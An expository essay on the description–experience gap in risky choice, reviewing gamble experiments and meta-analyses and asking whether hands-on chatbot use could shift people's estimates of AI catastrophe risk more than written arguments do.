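# The description–experience gap and changes of belief about AI risk

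## The question and the ideas it rests on

The description–experience gap is a difference in how people treat rare outcomes, depending on how they learn about them. People who read the probability of a rare outcome tend to choose as if it mattered more than its probability warrants, while people who see results one at a time, with no summary, tend to choose as if it mattered less. Psychologists found this pattern in experiments with small gambles for money, but it also bears on how people come to fear or dismiss larger risks.

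One such risk is a catastrophe caused by AI, which surveys usually describe as "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Could an evening with a chatbot change a person's estimate of that risk more than years of reading essays about it, and does research on decisions give any reason to think so?

A run of public changes of mind in 2023 prompted the question. OpenAI had released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. In May, Fortune (2023) reported that Geoffrey Hinton, who helped pioneer the technology behind these models, had resigned from Google to speak about the technology's dangers. Hinton told an interviewer "I have suddenly switched my views" on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, had what Time called a "visceral" reaction to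 ChatGPT.

Bengio's own account is the more useful of the two because it covers both his reading about AI risk and his use of ChatGPT. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio (2023) recalls evaluating a draft of *Human Compatible*, computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2019 book warning of a mismatch between what people intend and what AI systems do. He understood the argument and became more aware of the risk, but he still thought that AI research was on a good course and that human-level AI was decades to centuries away. When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures and found enough to conclude that deliberate reasoning was a long way off. Over the next month or two, he grew increasingly impressed. After GPT-4, he estimated with 90% confidence that human-level AI was 5 to 20 years away. His concern grew through the winter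 and spring, he started reading more about AI safety, and he concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

Bengio's case is a good deal messier than one evening of experience outweighing years of reading. His first sessions were, if anything, reassuring. The estimate he revised was a date, and his essay gives no probability of catastrophe. He also already knew Russell's argument when the chatbot came out, and someone who didn't might have been impressed by GPT-4 but not especially worried.

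AI researchers as a group did not make the same jump. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey by Grace and colleagues, compared answers from 2022, before ChatGPT, with answers from October 2023. The median probability that future AI advances would cause extinction or similar disempowerment was 5% both times, and the mean went from 15.7% to 16.2%. Researchers did come to expect human-level performance 13 to 48 years sooner, depending on how the question was phrased. Only 149 people answered the extinction question in 2022, and the survey did not follow individuals, so it could have missed a modest rise or large changes of mind by a few people, but it would probably have detected a general jump.

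### Two ways of learning about a risk

The example that best explains the gap is a decision about vaccination. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) begin by asking why doctors and patients so often disagree. A parent deciding whether to vaccinate a child against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis could have read on the National Immunization Program's website that up to 1 child in 1,000 develops a high fever after the vaccine and about 1 in 14,000 has a seizure. The doctor can read the same figures, but also remembers many children who had the injection without any trouble.

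That memory is what one should expect if the figures are right. At 1 seizure in 14,000 injections, a doctor who has given 1,000 has roughly a 93% chance of never having seen one. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, make a similar calculation for the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. If 2 children in 10,000 have a seizure, a doctor must give 3,466 injections to have an even chance of seeing at least one, and 23,024 to have a 99% chance. Most doctors' experience therefore consists of thousands of injections without a seizure.

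The parent has been told about seizures, while the doctor has a record with hardly any seizures in it. If the importance people give to a rare harm depends on how they learned of it, these two could disagree about the vaccine without disagreeing about any fact. Hertwig and colleagues offer this as an illustration. Their experiment tested students with gambles, and real doctors and parents differ in many other ways, including that the parent is deciding about their own child.

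A choice like the parent's is a decision from description, in which someone has told the chooser the possible outcomes and, usually, how probable each one is. In a decision from experience, the chooser has seen outcomes one at a time and has no summary of them. A doctor who ignored the statistics and relied on memory would be making a decision from experience. In practice most doctors have both kinds of knowledge, and so does anyone who reads about AI risk and then uses a chatbot.

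Hertwig and Wulff point out that descriptions can inform people about events that have not happened yet or that no one will ever live through. Experience often takes little effort to learn from and has immediate authority for the person who had it, but it is usually a small sample of what could have happened. They treat description and experience as ends of a scale, with a vivid story closer to experience than a table of statistics is. They also note that many descriptions contain no probabilities. A warning that secondhand smoke damages health is a description, and so is a long essay on AI catastrophe that contains no probability estimate.

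For AI, the counterpart of the doctor's injections is hands-on use, meaning direct interaction with an AI system rather than reading or hearing about one. The analogy is imperfect because an evening of hands-on use gives a person experience of a chatbot, not of the catastrophe the essays describe.

### Weights, beliefs and rare events

Hertwig and colleagues counted an event as rare if its probability was 20% or less, a threshold they admitted was chosen "somewhat arbitrarily". In a gamble, the experimenter sets the probability and so knows whether an event is rare. Nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe, and people disagree even about whether it is rare. The researchers' median estimate of 5% is well below 20%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put an adapted version of the same question to the audience of a public event at Harvard University,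 and the median answer beforehand was in the range from 40% to 60%. These people had chosen to attend an event on AI risk, so their answers don't show what the public thinks. Still, a theory about rare events does not obviously apply to someone who thinks a catastrophe is about as likely as not.

Answers like these are stated probabilities, the numbers people give when asked how likely an event is. They are easy to collect but depend heavily on the wording of the question. When the survey of AI researchers asked about extinction caused by "human inability to control" advanced AI, the median was 10%, double the figure for the broader question, although loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* also mentions a more extreme case from research by Karger and colleagues. College graduates' estimates of existential risk from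 AI differed by a factor of nearly a million between two ways of asking, and were much lower when the question included example odds of other improbable events.

The choice experiments measure something else. The oldest rule for choosing between gambles is to multiply each amount of money by its probability, add up the results and take the option with the highest total:

EV = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + …

Here each x is an amount and each p is its probability. Real choices depart from this rule. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes the departures by replacing each probability with a decision weight. A decision weight is the influence an outcome has on a choice, which researchers infer from the choice itself rather than by asking the chooser. A person overweights an outcome when its decision weight is larger than its true probability, and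 underweights it when the weight is smaller.

Two people can hold the same belief about how likely a loss is but give it different weights when they decide what to do. In an invented example, Ann and Ben each face a 10% chance of losing $100, and both know this. Each can pay a fee to remove the risk. Ann pays $20, while Ben refuses to pay even $5. Suppose, for simplicity, that the badness of a loss is proportional to its size for both of them. Then Ann has acted as if the loss had a weight of at least 0.20, and Ben as if its weight were below 0.05, so Ann's weight is more than four times Ben's.

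Writers on the gap often say that people choose "as if" a rare event were less probable than it is. This wording leaves open what probability people would state if asked. Hertwig and colleagues expected people to underweight rare events even when they could state the probabilities accurately.

The distinction matters for AI because research on the gap is mostly about what people choose, while the argument about chatbots is mostly about what people say. A finding that experience lowers the weight of a rare event in choices does not by itself show whether a stated probability will rise or fall. A stated probability could also stay the same while its weight in decisions changes. Bengio writes that he understood Russell's arguments "intellectually" while "somehow looking the other way". One could read that as a belief he already held but gave little weight when deciding what to work on. His essay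 does not settle whether this reading is right, since his forecast of when human-level AI would arrive changed in the same months.

### Three claims in one question

There are three claims in the idea that a chatbot can do what essays could not, and any of them could be false even if the others are true.

One claim is that hands-on use changes people's estimates by a larger amount than text does. Some organisations already act on a similar idea. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) defends the gradual release of stronger systems partly because it lets people "personally experience the benefits and downsides". CivAI, a Californian non-profit, builds live demonstrations meant to give people a "gut-level understanding of AI". Neither policy shows that the claim is true. To test it, a researcher would have to give comparable people either a chatbot or an essay and measure how far each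 group's estimates moved. Bengio's history can't replace that comparison, because he encountered the book years before the chatbot.

A large effect could raise or lower people's estimates, so the claim that they rise needs separate evidence. OpenAI's wording covers good experiences as well as bad ones, and someone who spends the evening getting help with a tax form may well feel calmer afterwards. In the vaccination example, the doctor has far more experience than the parent and is, if anything, less worried. Taken literally, the research on the gap predicts that ordinary chatbot use will make people less concerned, because ordinary use never includes a catastrophe. CivAI's demonstrations are different because someone chose them to show what can go wrong, so a person who watches one is not seeing a random sample of what AI systems do.

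Testing for direction requires asking the same people before and after they use a chatbot, preferably alongside a comparison group that doesn't use one, because a week of alarming news could raise everyone's answers. Studies of argument need the same precautions. The Harvard study surveyed its audience before and after a public event, so it provides evidence about how such an event affects opinions, but not about the effect of chatbots.

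The remaining claim is that the description–experience gap caused the changes of belief. Even if hands-on use did move people further than essays, and moved them upward, the gap might have had nothing to do with it. In the vaccination example, the parent and the doctor have equivalent information and differ only in how they got it. But Bengio could not have learned from a 2019 book what GPT-4 would be able to do in 2023, so using the model gave him new information as well as experience. A careful written report of the same abilities, with examples, might have shortened his forecast just as much. To show that experience itself made the difference, an experiment would have to give two groups the same facts about the same system, letting one group read them and the other discover them by using it.

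## How the choice experiments work and what they found

An experiment on the description–experience gap gives two groups of people the same choice. One group reads what each option pays and how often, and the other has to find out by trying the options. Researchers mostly use gambles for small sums of money, which lets them set the outcomes and probabilities exactly. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) compares these gambles to the fruit fly in biology, because they are a convenient model for studying decisions in general, though a "somewhat odd" one, since they have no real content or context.

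### Three designs

In a decision from description, the participant might read that option A gives an 80% chance of $4 and otherwise nothing, while option B gives $3 for sure. They pick one and usually move on without seeing the result. In a decision from experience, the participant sees two buttons, one for each option, with nothing to indicate what they pay. Each click produces a random outcome from that option. *The description–experience gap in risky choice* (Hertwig and Erev, 2009) describes three versions of this task, which differ in which clicks count for money and what the screen shows.

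In the sampling paradigm, people can try both buttons as often as they like, in any order, before choosing one. Someone might click the first button three times and see 4, 4 and 0, then click the other twice and see 3 and 3. Earlier draws don't change the odds of later ones. When people feel ready, they choose a button and get one final draw from it, which is the only draw that affects their pay.

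In the partial-feedback design, every click is a real choice, with no free exploration beforehand, and the screen shows only what the chosen button paid. Participants start knowing nothing about either button, so they have to learn about the buttons while trying to earn, and these goals can conflict. A person who gets a bad result from one button early on may stop pressing it and never find out that the result was unusual.

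The full-feedback design removes that conflict. After each click, the screen shows what the chosen button paid and what the other one would have paid, so people never have to press a button just to learn about it. Someone who presses the safe button 100 times also sees 100 results from the risky one.

Hertwig and Erev compare all three designs with written descriptions, using the same six problems. Each problem offered a safe option and a risky one with two possible outcomes, and the rarer outcome had a probability of 10% or less. Twenty people took part in each version. In the two feedback designs, they made 100 choices per problem, and the experimenters paid them for one choice picked at random. People who learned from experience tended to choose the risky option when its good outcome was common and the safe option when the good outcome was rare. People who read descriptions tended to do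 the reverse. The gap appeared in all three designs, so it does not depend on free exploration or on making the same choice many times.

### The 2004 experiment

When Hertwig and colleagues ran their experiment, it was not yet clear whether learning from experience changed people's choices. Greg Barron and Ido Erev, two of the team, had published results from the partial-feedback design in 2003. Their participants chose an 80% chance of 4 over a sure 3 in 63% of cases, compared with 20% of participants in Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 study, which described the options in writing. But Barron and Erev's participants chose repeatedly, while Kahneman and Tversky's chose once, so repetition could have explained the difference. The sampling paradigm separates the two explanations because people learn from experience but make only one choice that counts.

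The participants were 100 students at the Technion, a university in Haifa. Half read the problems and half sampled them. Each student worked on three of the six problems, so 25 readers and 25 samplers answered each problem. Everyone received $4.50 for turning up, plus 2 cents per point. The table gives all six problems, with each option's expected value in brackets.

| Problem | Option with the higher expected value | Other option | Rare event | Readers choosing the higher | Samplers choosing the higher |
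|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% chance of 4 (3.2) | 3 for sure (3) | getting 0 | 36% | 88% |
| 2 | 20% chance of 4 (0.8) | 25% chance of 3 (0.75) | winning 4 | 64% | 44% |
| 3 | lose 3 for sure (−3) | 10% chance of losing 32 (−3.2) | losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| 4 | lose 3 for sure (−3) | 80% chance of losing 4 (−3.2) | losing 0 | 28% | 56% |
| 5 | 10% chance of 32 (3.2) | 3 for sure (3) | winning 32 | 48% | 20% |
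| 6 | 2.5% chance of 32 (0.8) | 25% chance of 3 (0.75) | winning 32 | 64% | 12% |

Readers and samplers differed by 36 percentage points on average. The difference was statistically significant in every problem except Problem 2.

In all six problems, the groups differed in the direction one would expect if the rare event mattered less to samplers than to readers. In Problem 1, where the rare event is the disappointing one, samplers took the gamble far more often than readers did. In Problem 5, where the rare event is a large win, they took it less often. The difference also changed direction between the two problems about losses, so sampling did not make people consistently bolder or more cautious.

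This consistency is stronger evidence than any single percentage in the table, because each group had only 25 people. For Problem 3, the 95% confidence interval for the 36-point difference is roughly 10 to 62 points. The samplers' choices also correlated strongly (0.93) with those of Barron and Erev's participants on the same six problems. Hertwig and colleagues concluded that the description–experience gap came from learning from experience rather than from choosing repeatedly.

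The average gap of 36 points is probably larger than a random set of gambles would give, because the researchers used problems in which the two options have nearly equal expected values and in which overweighting and underweighting a rare event lead to different choices. But this selection can't account for the whole effect. For a later competition at the Technion, organisers drew 120 problems at random, each offering a safe option and a risky one, and invited teams to predict what people would choose. Wulff and colleagues calculate gaps of 29 and 31 points for the partial-feedback versions of the competition's two sets of 60 problems.

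### Problem 3 and the weighting function

Problem 3 has the form of many decisions about disasters. A person can accept a small certain cost or risk a much larger one. The gamble's expected value is

0.1 × (−32) + 0.9 × 0 = −3.2

which is slightly worse than losing 3 for sure. Sixteen of the 25 readers accepted the sure loss. Only 7 of the 25 samplers did, and the other 18 risked losing 32 to avoid losing 3.

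Suppose first that the badness of a loss is proportional to its size, and call the decision weight of the large loss w. Accepting the sure loss then makes sense if w × 32 is greater than 3, that is, if w is above about 9.4%. The true probability of 10% is only just above that threshold, so someone who overweights the large loss will accept the sure one, but slight underweighting is enough to make them gamble.

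Prospect theory predicts what the readers did. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman published a revised version, cumulative prospect theory, with a formula that turns a probability p into a decision weight. For a gamble with a single possible loss, the weight is

w(p) = p^d / (p^d + (1 − p)^d)^(1/d)

Researchers use people's choices to estimate d, a number that describes how far their weights depart from the true probabilities. If d is 1, every weight equals its probability, and if d is somewhat below 1, people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. Tversky and Kahneman estimated d at 0.69 for losses.

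For a 1% chance of a loss, 0.01^0.69 is about 0.0417 and 0.99^0.69 is about 0.993. Their sum is 1.035, which raised to the power 1/0.69 is about 1.051. The weight is therefore 0.0417 / 1.051, or about 4%. A person who chooses in this way gives a 1% chance of losing $10,000 about four times the weight its probability warrants. The expected loss is $100, but if the badness of a loss is again proportional to its size, this person would pay up to about $400 to insure against it. The same formula gives a 10% chance of loss a weight of 17% and a 90% chance a weight of only 77%.

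With a weight of 17%, the possible loss in Problem 3 counts as 0.17 × 32, or about 5.4. That is well above the sure loss of 3, so the formula predicts that readers will accept the sure loss, as most did. But Tversky and Kahneman estimated 0.69 from gambles with stated probabilities, and there was no reason to assume it would also describe people who learn by sampling.

It is less clear that the samplers underweighted the loss. Prospect theory also assumes that losing 32 points is less than 32/3 times as bad as losing 3, because each further point lost hurts a little less. Under the 1992 estimate of this effect, which raises the size of each loss to the power 0.88, the sure loss is the better choice only if w is above about 12.5%. The readers' predicted weight of 17% is above that threshold, but a sampler who weighted the loss at its true probability of 10% would have taken the gamble. On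 these assumptions, Problem 3 shows that samplers gave the loss less weight than readers did, but it does not show that they underweighted it.

The gap is a difference between two percentages of choices, so the 36 points in Problem 3 are not a difference in how likely the two groups thought the loss was. They are also hard to convert into a difference in weights, because the size of the gap depends on how close the options are. Suppose readers give the large loss a weight of 17% and samplers give it 8%, and the sure loss is 1 instead of 3. If badness is proportional to size, anyone whose weight is above about 3% should accept the sure loss. Both groups would accept it and the gap would disappear, even though their weights were still far apart. The readers and samplers were different people, so the experiment did not show anyone changing their mind.

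### The 2018 meta-analysis

Wulff and colleagues combined most of the available research on the sampling paradigm, using the original records of individual choices instead of published averages. They obtained 80 data sets from 28 papers, with 45,239 decisions from experience by 4,400 people and 31,353 decisions from description by 2,208 people. They also asked researchers for unpublished results and included an online replication of the 2004 experiment that two of them had run.

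To measure the gap, the researchers had to exclude studies that had no description group and studies in which the experimenter decided how many samples people saw or tried to make the gap smaller. That left 33 or 35 data sets, depending on how they scored the gap.

One scoring method, which follows the 2004 experiment, identifies the rare event in each problem and checks whether samplers chose as if it mattered less to them than to readers. The average gap by this method was 9.7 percentage points, and 21 of 33 data sets showed a gap in the expected direction. The other method uses cumulative prospect theory with the 1992 parameters to predict which option a person would choose. Samplers' choices matched the predictions 13.4 percentage points less often than readers' choices did, and 29 of 35 data sets showed a difference in that direction. There were slight signs of publication bias, but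 correcting for it did not change either result.

The average gap of 10 to 13 points is far smaller than the 36 points of the 2004 experiment, and much of the difference comes from the kind of choice people faced. When one option was safe and the other risky, the gap was about 20 points by either method. When both were risky, it was about 7.5 points by the prospect-theory method and 2.1 points by the other, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Hertwig and Wulff later summarized the meta-analysis as finding a gap of 18.7 points for a risky option against a safe one and 7 points for two risky options. Only 28% of the choices in the analysis included a safe option, so the overall average mostly reflects choices between two risky options.

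A choice between two risky options can hide the gap because both options may contain a rare event. In Problem 2 of the 2004 experiment, people chose between a 20% chance of 4 and a 25% chance of 3. If samplers give both wins too little weight, both options become less attractive and their choice may not change. Problem 6 also had two risky options, but the chances of winning were 2.5% and 25%, and the gap was 52 points. Wulff and colleagues estimate that 40% of the choices between two risky options could not have revealed a gap, compared with 13% of those that included a safe option.

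In choices between a safe and a risky option, the gap was also larger when the event was rarer, averaging 23.5 points for probabilities below about 15% and 17.1 points for higher ones. Hertwig and Wulff report an average of 13.3 points for events with a probability of 5% or less, which includes choices between two risky options. These events are still fairly common compared with a vaccine side effect that affects one child in 14,000. The rarest event in the 2004 experiment had a probability of 1 in 40, and the meta-analysis can't show whether the gap keeps growing at probabilities hundreds of times smaller.

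The gap was about the same whether or not people could earn a bonus from their choices, so careless answers from people with nothing at stake are unlikely to explain it. The gap shrank somewhat as participants worked through a series of problems.

A smaller review in the same paper covers the partial-feedback design. The average gap was 21.4 points by the first method, more than twice the gap in the sampling paradigm. But 86% of the partial-feedback choices included a safe option. When Wulff and colleagues compared only choices between a safe option and a risky one with a fairly rare event, the gap was more than 20 points in both designs.

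Rare events may not explain all of these differences. In *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins*, Ludvig and Spetch (2011) used risky options with two equally likely outcomes, so neither outcome was rare. People who read about the options still chose differently from people who experienced them. Those who learned from experience took more risks with gains than with losses, the reverse of the usual pattern for described gambles. A difference between choices from description and choices from experience therefore does not by itself show that rare events are responsible.

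### Studies since 2022

In more recent work, researchers mostly assume the gap exists and study when it appears and what produces it. Some of them reuse the data that Wulff and colleagues collected. *Predecisional information search adaptively reduces three types of uncertainty*, for example, analyses 40,081 decisions from that data, but it is about how people search before they choose. It can't count as independent confirmation of the gap.

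Klingebiel and Zhu (2022) report two laboratory studies and review earlier ones in *Sample decisions with description and experience*. They point out that the two groups usually get different information, as well as getting it in different ways. Readers get the true probabilities, while samplers get only the frequencies in the draws they saw, which justify less confidence about which option is better. They found that people's choices respond to this difference in confidence, which is relevant to the dispute over what causes the gap.

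In *Comparing experience- and description-based economic preferences across 11 countries*, the broadest recent comparison, Anlló, Bavard and colleagues (2024) found that people in all 11 countries, when learning from experience, judged how rewarding an option was by the context in which they met it. Choices from description varied more with culture. The study did not test how people weight rare events, but it gives some reason to doubt that results from readers in one country will hold for readers elsewhere.

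Tiede, Gaissmaier and Pachur (2024) come closer to a new test of the gap in *Is There a Description–Experience Gap in Choices*. Most earlier studies had described both options to one group and let another group sample both. Outside the laboratory, people often know one option from experience and have only read about the other, like a patient comparing their usual medicine with a new one described in a leaflet. Their two experiments included this mixed case. They fitted cumulative prospect theory to the choices, using the outcomes each person had read or seen, to estimate how people weighted probabilities and valued amounts.

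When both options were described or both were experienced, the estimates differed clearly between the two groups, as previous research would suggest. When people chose between a described option and an experienced one, the researchers found no such difference, and participants did not favour either kind. People seem to have converted the two options into common terms before comparing them. So when someone learns about an option from experience, the weight they give to a rare outcome may depend on how they learned about the alternative.

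## Why sampled rare events get too little weight

Part of the gap arises because people usually stop sampling before they have seen a rare event as often as its probability implies, and many never see it at all. Psychologists have also proposed causes in memory and attention, but they disagree about how much these add to the gap.

### Small samples

In the 2004 experiment, the median student drew 15 times before choosing, or about seven times per button. More than half finished with one button before trying the other. Hertwig and colleagues suggest that people may stop at around seven draws per button because short-term memory holds about that many items.

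Small samples of rare events are lopsided. Hertwig and colleagues imagine 1,000 people who each draw 20 times from an option whose rare event has a probability of 10%. The chance that a person sees the event exactly k times is

P(k) = C(20, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(20 − k)

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to place k events among 20 draws. About 122 people never see the event and 270 see it once, so 392 of the 1,000 would probably underestimate it. Another 285 see it twice, which is exactly its true rate, and 323 see it more often than that. The average over all 1,000 people is still correct, because some of the 323 see the event four or five times. But each person makes a choice from their own sample, and more of the samples are too low than too high. The imbalance grows when the event is rarer or the sample is smaller.

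In the 2004 experiment, 78% of the samples contained the rare event less often than its probability implied. The share was 68% in four of the problems, but 49 of 50 samples fell short in Problems 1 and 4, where the event had a probability of 20%. Independent draws would not normally produce so many shortfalls, whatever the sample size. The samples may therefore have been unusually unrepresentative, which would have widened the description–experience gap.

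The outcomes the students saw made a large difference to their choices. In Problem 3, they chose between losing 3 for sure and a 10% chance of losing 32. All 12 students who saw the large loss less often than expected took the gamble, but only 6 of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected did. The other 7 (54%) accepted the sure loss, which is not far from the 64% of readers who accepted it.

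Participants in later studies searched only a little longer. Wulff and colleagues found a median of 20 draws across 55 data sets, and 14 when one option was safe. In 36% of trials, people missed at least one possible outcome. The frequencies they saw matched the true probabilities in only 1% of trials.

Stopping early has the advantage of making the choice look easier. The average payoffs of the two options typically differed by about 40% in people's samples, compared with 19% in the written descriptions. After someone has drawn seven times from each button, one option often looks clearly better, and they have little reason to continue.

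With real risks, even years of experience can be a small sample. If an event has probability p on each occasion, the chance of never seeing it in n occasions is (1 − p)^n. This is how Hertwig and Wulff arrive at the 3,466 injections that give a doctor an even chance of seeing a seizure, at a rate of 2 in 10,000:

0.9998^n = 0.5, so n = ln 0.5 / ln 0.9998 ≈ 3,466

The caption to their graph of this calculation mistakenly gives the rate as 2 in 100,000. At that rate, the doctor would need about 34,700 injections. The correct rate, 2 in 10,000, is the lowest in the range they cite. At the highest, 16 in 10,000, the doctor would need 433 injections.

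Small samples lead most people to underestimate a rare harm and a few to overestimate it greatly. After 1,000 vaccine injections at the lower seizure rate, about 82% of doctors have seen no seizures. The other 18% have seen at least one, so seizures are at least five times as common in their own records as they really are.

### Recent results and remembered cases

People may also give more weight to what they saw last, an effect called recency. This could lower the weight of a rare event even after long sampling, because a rare event usually has not happened recently. Hertwig and colleagues tested for recency by splitting each student's draws from each button into an earlier and a later half. For each half, they predicted that the student would choose the button that had paid more on average. Predictions from the later half matched 75% of choices, compared with 59% for the earlier half.

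Only 10 of the 21 studies that Wulff and colleagues reviewed found recency, while 9 found no effect and 2 found that earlier draws mattered more. Recency also depended on whether people could decide when to stop sampling, which suggests a different explanation for the 2004 result. If people stop once a run of good results has persuaded them, their last draws will agree with their choice even if they weighted every draw equally.

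Someone with a lot of experience might still draw on only a few cases. Hertwig and Wulff suggest that a doctor may think back to a handful of episodes, or to a group of patients similar to the current one, rather than everything they have seen. Suppose the true rate of bad results is 10%, and a person has seen exactly 10 in 100. If they recall five of the 100 results at random, there is a 58% chance that none of the five is bad, even though their full experience matched the true rate. Similarity can also have the reverse effect, since a doctor whose current patient closely resembles the one child who had a seizure may well recall that child first.

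Hertwig and colleagues mention a study in which bumblebees looking for food also seemed to underrate rare events. Its author thought that limits on the bees' memory were part of the reason.

### The attention a description brings

Some of the gap could come from the people who read descriptions, rather than from those who sample. A written gamble displays a 2.5% chance of winning as prominently as everything else, so readers see it. Hertwig and Wulff use the term "mere-presentation effect" for the extra influence an event can gain from appearing in words or pictures. In one study they cite, people judged events such as committing an armed robbery and getting arrested to be more likely after imagining them, and in some cases the exercise also changed their behaviour.

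Hertwig and Wulff describe how people become more confident in an assertion when they meet it repeatedly, whether or not it is true. They also describe how people judge a general risk to be more likely when someone breaks it down into parts, for example by listing lung cancer, heart disease, asthma attacks and so on instead of "health risks of secondhand smoke".

All of these effects concern what people believe, so they bear more directly on stated probabilities than most research on the gap does. They can also occur when a text contains no numbers. A long essay describing several ways AI could cause a catastrophe might raise a reader's estimate partly through its detail, even if the reader finds the arguments only moderately convincing. If so, written arguments should be fairly effective, which makes it harder to explain why a chatbot would change beliefs more.

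### The dispute over sampling error

Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, objected that it is misleading to say samplers underweight a rare event if they have not seen it often enough. They pointed out that a sample can misrepresent the true probabilities, that people can misjudge the frequencies in their sample, and that they can then give those judged probabilities too much or too little weight. Only giving them too little weight is underweighting in prospect theory's sense. The misrepresentation, called sampling error, is statistical, not psychological.

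In Problem 6, people chose between a 2.5% chance of winning 32 and a 25% chance of winning 3. If 100 people draw eight times from each option, about 82 will see only zeros from the first, but only 10 will see only zeros from the second. For about 73 of the 100, the choice will look like one between nothing and a possible win of 3. They should choose the second option, so we can't infer from their choice how they would treat a 2.5% chance of winning 32 if they knew it existed.

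Fox and Hadar obtained the 2004 data and checked how many of the samplers' choices agreed with prospect theory, using the parameters that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992. The share was 27% using the true probabilities but 69% using the frequencies each student had seen, compared with 63% for readers. They also repeated the experiment with 46 students at Ben-Gurion University, who had to recall the outcomes and estimate their probabilities. The estimates were typically within about 6 percentage points of the frequencies the students had seen, and 63% of the students' choices agreed with the theory based on those estimates. Fox and Hadar concluded that, given the frequencies they saw, samplers overweight rare events much as readers do.

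The agreement is weaker evidence for the theory than it seems, because many of the choices were too easy to test it. Almost any theory of choice predicts that a student who has seen only zeros from one button and a few 3s from the other will pick the second. A better test is to make sure people see the rare event as often as its probability implies, then check whether the gap remains.

Wulff and colleagues collected studies that controlled sampling, for example by requiring 100 draws or fixing which outcomes appeared. The average gap was 14.8 points, with results ranging from 3.5 to 26.1. Most of these studies offered a safe option and a risky one, so the fair comparison is with the usual gap for such choices, about 20 points, rather than the 9.7-point average for studies with ordinary sampling. Controlling the samples therefore seems to shrink the gap without removing it. In ordinary trials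 where people happened to see frequencies close to the true ones, Wulff and colleagues still found a gap in five of the six problems with enough data. They regard sampling error as the largest cause but not the only one.

The dispute matters for AI because someone who has read about AI catastrophe already knows that it is possible, unlike a student who never drew the loss of 32 and so didn't know about it. If nearly all of the gap came from not knowing about the rare event, the gap would give little reason to expect an evening with a chatbot to change that reader's mind in either direction.

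### What remains when samples are representative

Greg Barron, who was on the 2004 team, answered Fox and Hadar with an experiment that eliminated sampling error, reported in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013). The researchers first asked 121 students in Boston to choose repeatedly between written gambles. In one version, the students chose between a 10% chance of $40 and a 90% chance of a smaller amount, which the researchers adjusted until each student found the two gambles about equally attractive.

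The students then chose once more between gambles they had found about equal. Half read the probabilities again. The others had to draw all 100 balls from each of two boxes, one at a time, without putting any back. They could keep a tally, and most did. This gave them enough information to know the exact probabilities, but only 38% of them chose the riskier gamble, compared with 56% of those who read the probabilities.

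This is good evidence that something besides sampling error contributes to the gap. It doesn't show that the people who drew the balls underweighted the rare win, because they may have overweighted it by less than the readers did. Barron and Ursino also acknowledge a weakness in the design. The students had found the gambles equally attractive when they were written down, so the format of the final choice was new for those who drew balls but not for the readers.

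Aydogan and Gao (2020), in *Experience and rationality under risk*, measured the weights themselves. They first measured how much each of 89 students in Rotterdam valued different amounts of money. They could then calculate the sure amount that a student should find exactly as good as any given gamble if the student weighted the probabilities correctly. A student who preferred the gamble to that amount was overweighting the chance of the better prize, and one who preferred the sure amount was underweighting it. As in Boston, some students read the probabilities and the rest drew every ball, this time from urns of 20.

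The students who drew balls overweighted rare outcomes less than the readers did, but as a group they did not underweight them. For outcomes with probabilities of 5% and 10%, their choices did not differ significantly from what correct weighting would produce. Ten of the 43 students who drew balls individually underweighted rare outcomes, compared with 4 of the 45 readers.

Aydogan and Gao also explain how sampling error can produce a gap even if everyone weights what they saw in the same way. Suppose half of a group never see a 10% event and the other half see it once in five draws. The average rate they see is 10%, which is correct. With the 1992 formula for losses, those who saw 20% give the event a weight of about 26%, and those who never saw it give it a weight of 0. The average weight is 13%, whereas a reader told "10%" would give it 17%. A researcher who looked only at the group's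 choices might mistake this effect of sampling error for a change in how people weight probabilities.

In *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2022) made the most thorough attempt to separate the causes. They divided 198 people in Nottingham into five groups, and each person chose between gambles and sure sums of money. A deck of cards in two colours determined the result of each gamble, and the groups differed in how they learned the deck's contents.

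| What people saw | Record of the cards on screen | Knew the contents of the whole deck |
|---|---|---|
| Written percentages | Not needed | Yes |
| All 40 cards, one at a time | Yes | Yes |
| All 40 cards, one at a time | No | Yes, if they remembered |
| All 40 cards, one at a time | Yes | No, because nobody told them these were all the cards |
| 18 of the 40 cards | Yes | No |

Comparing groups that differ in one respect isolates one possible cause. For example, removing the record tests the effect of memory. Not telling people that they have seen the whole deck tests for ambiguity aversion, a dislike of uncertain probabilities. Showing only 18 cards introduces sampling error, because no sample of 18 could exactly match the proportions in these decks.

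The overall gap was 9.35 points, close to the average that Wulff and colleagues found. When the causes were considered one at a time, only seeing the rare event too seldom had a statistically significant effect on the gap. Cubitt and colleagues also estimated decision weights and found that people who saw all 40 cards generally overweighted rare events, as did people who read descriptions.

There was some evidence that memory matters. Without the record on screen, people gave very unlikely wins less weight than readers did. This evidence is weak because it came from one of many comparisons. But the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of memory. Each group had only about 40 people, and the gap between readers and people without a record was not statistically significant, even though it was slightly larger than the average in earlier research.

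The results of these experiments are more consistent than the dispute suggests. People who choose from small samples often act as if a rare event hardly matters, mainly because they have seen it rarely or not at all. When the event appears in their sample as often as its probability implies, they seem to give it somewhat less weight than people who read the odds, but usually no less than its probability warrants.

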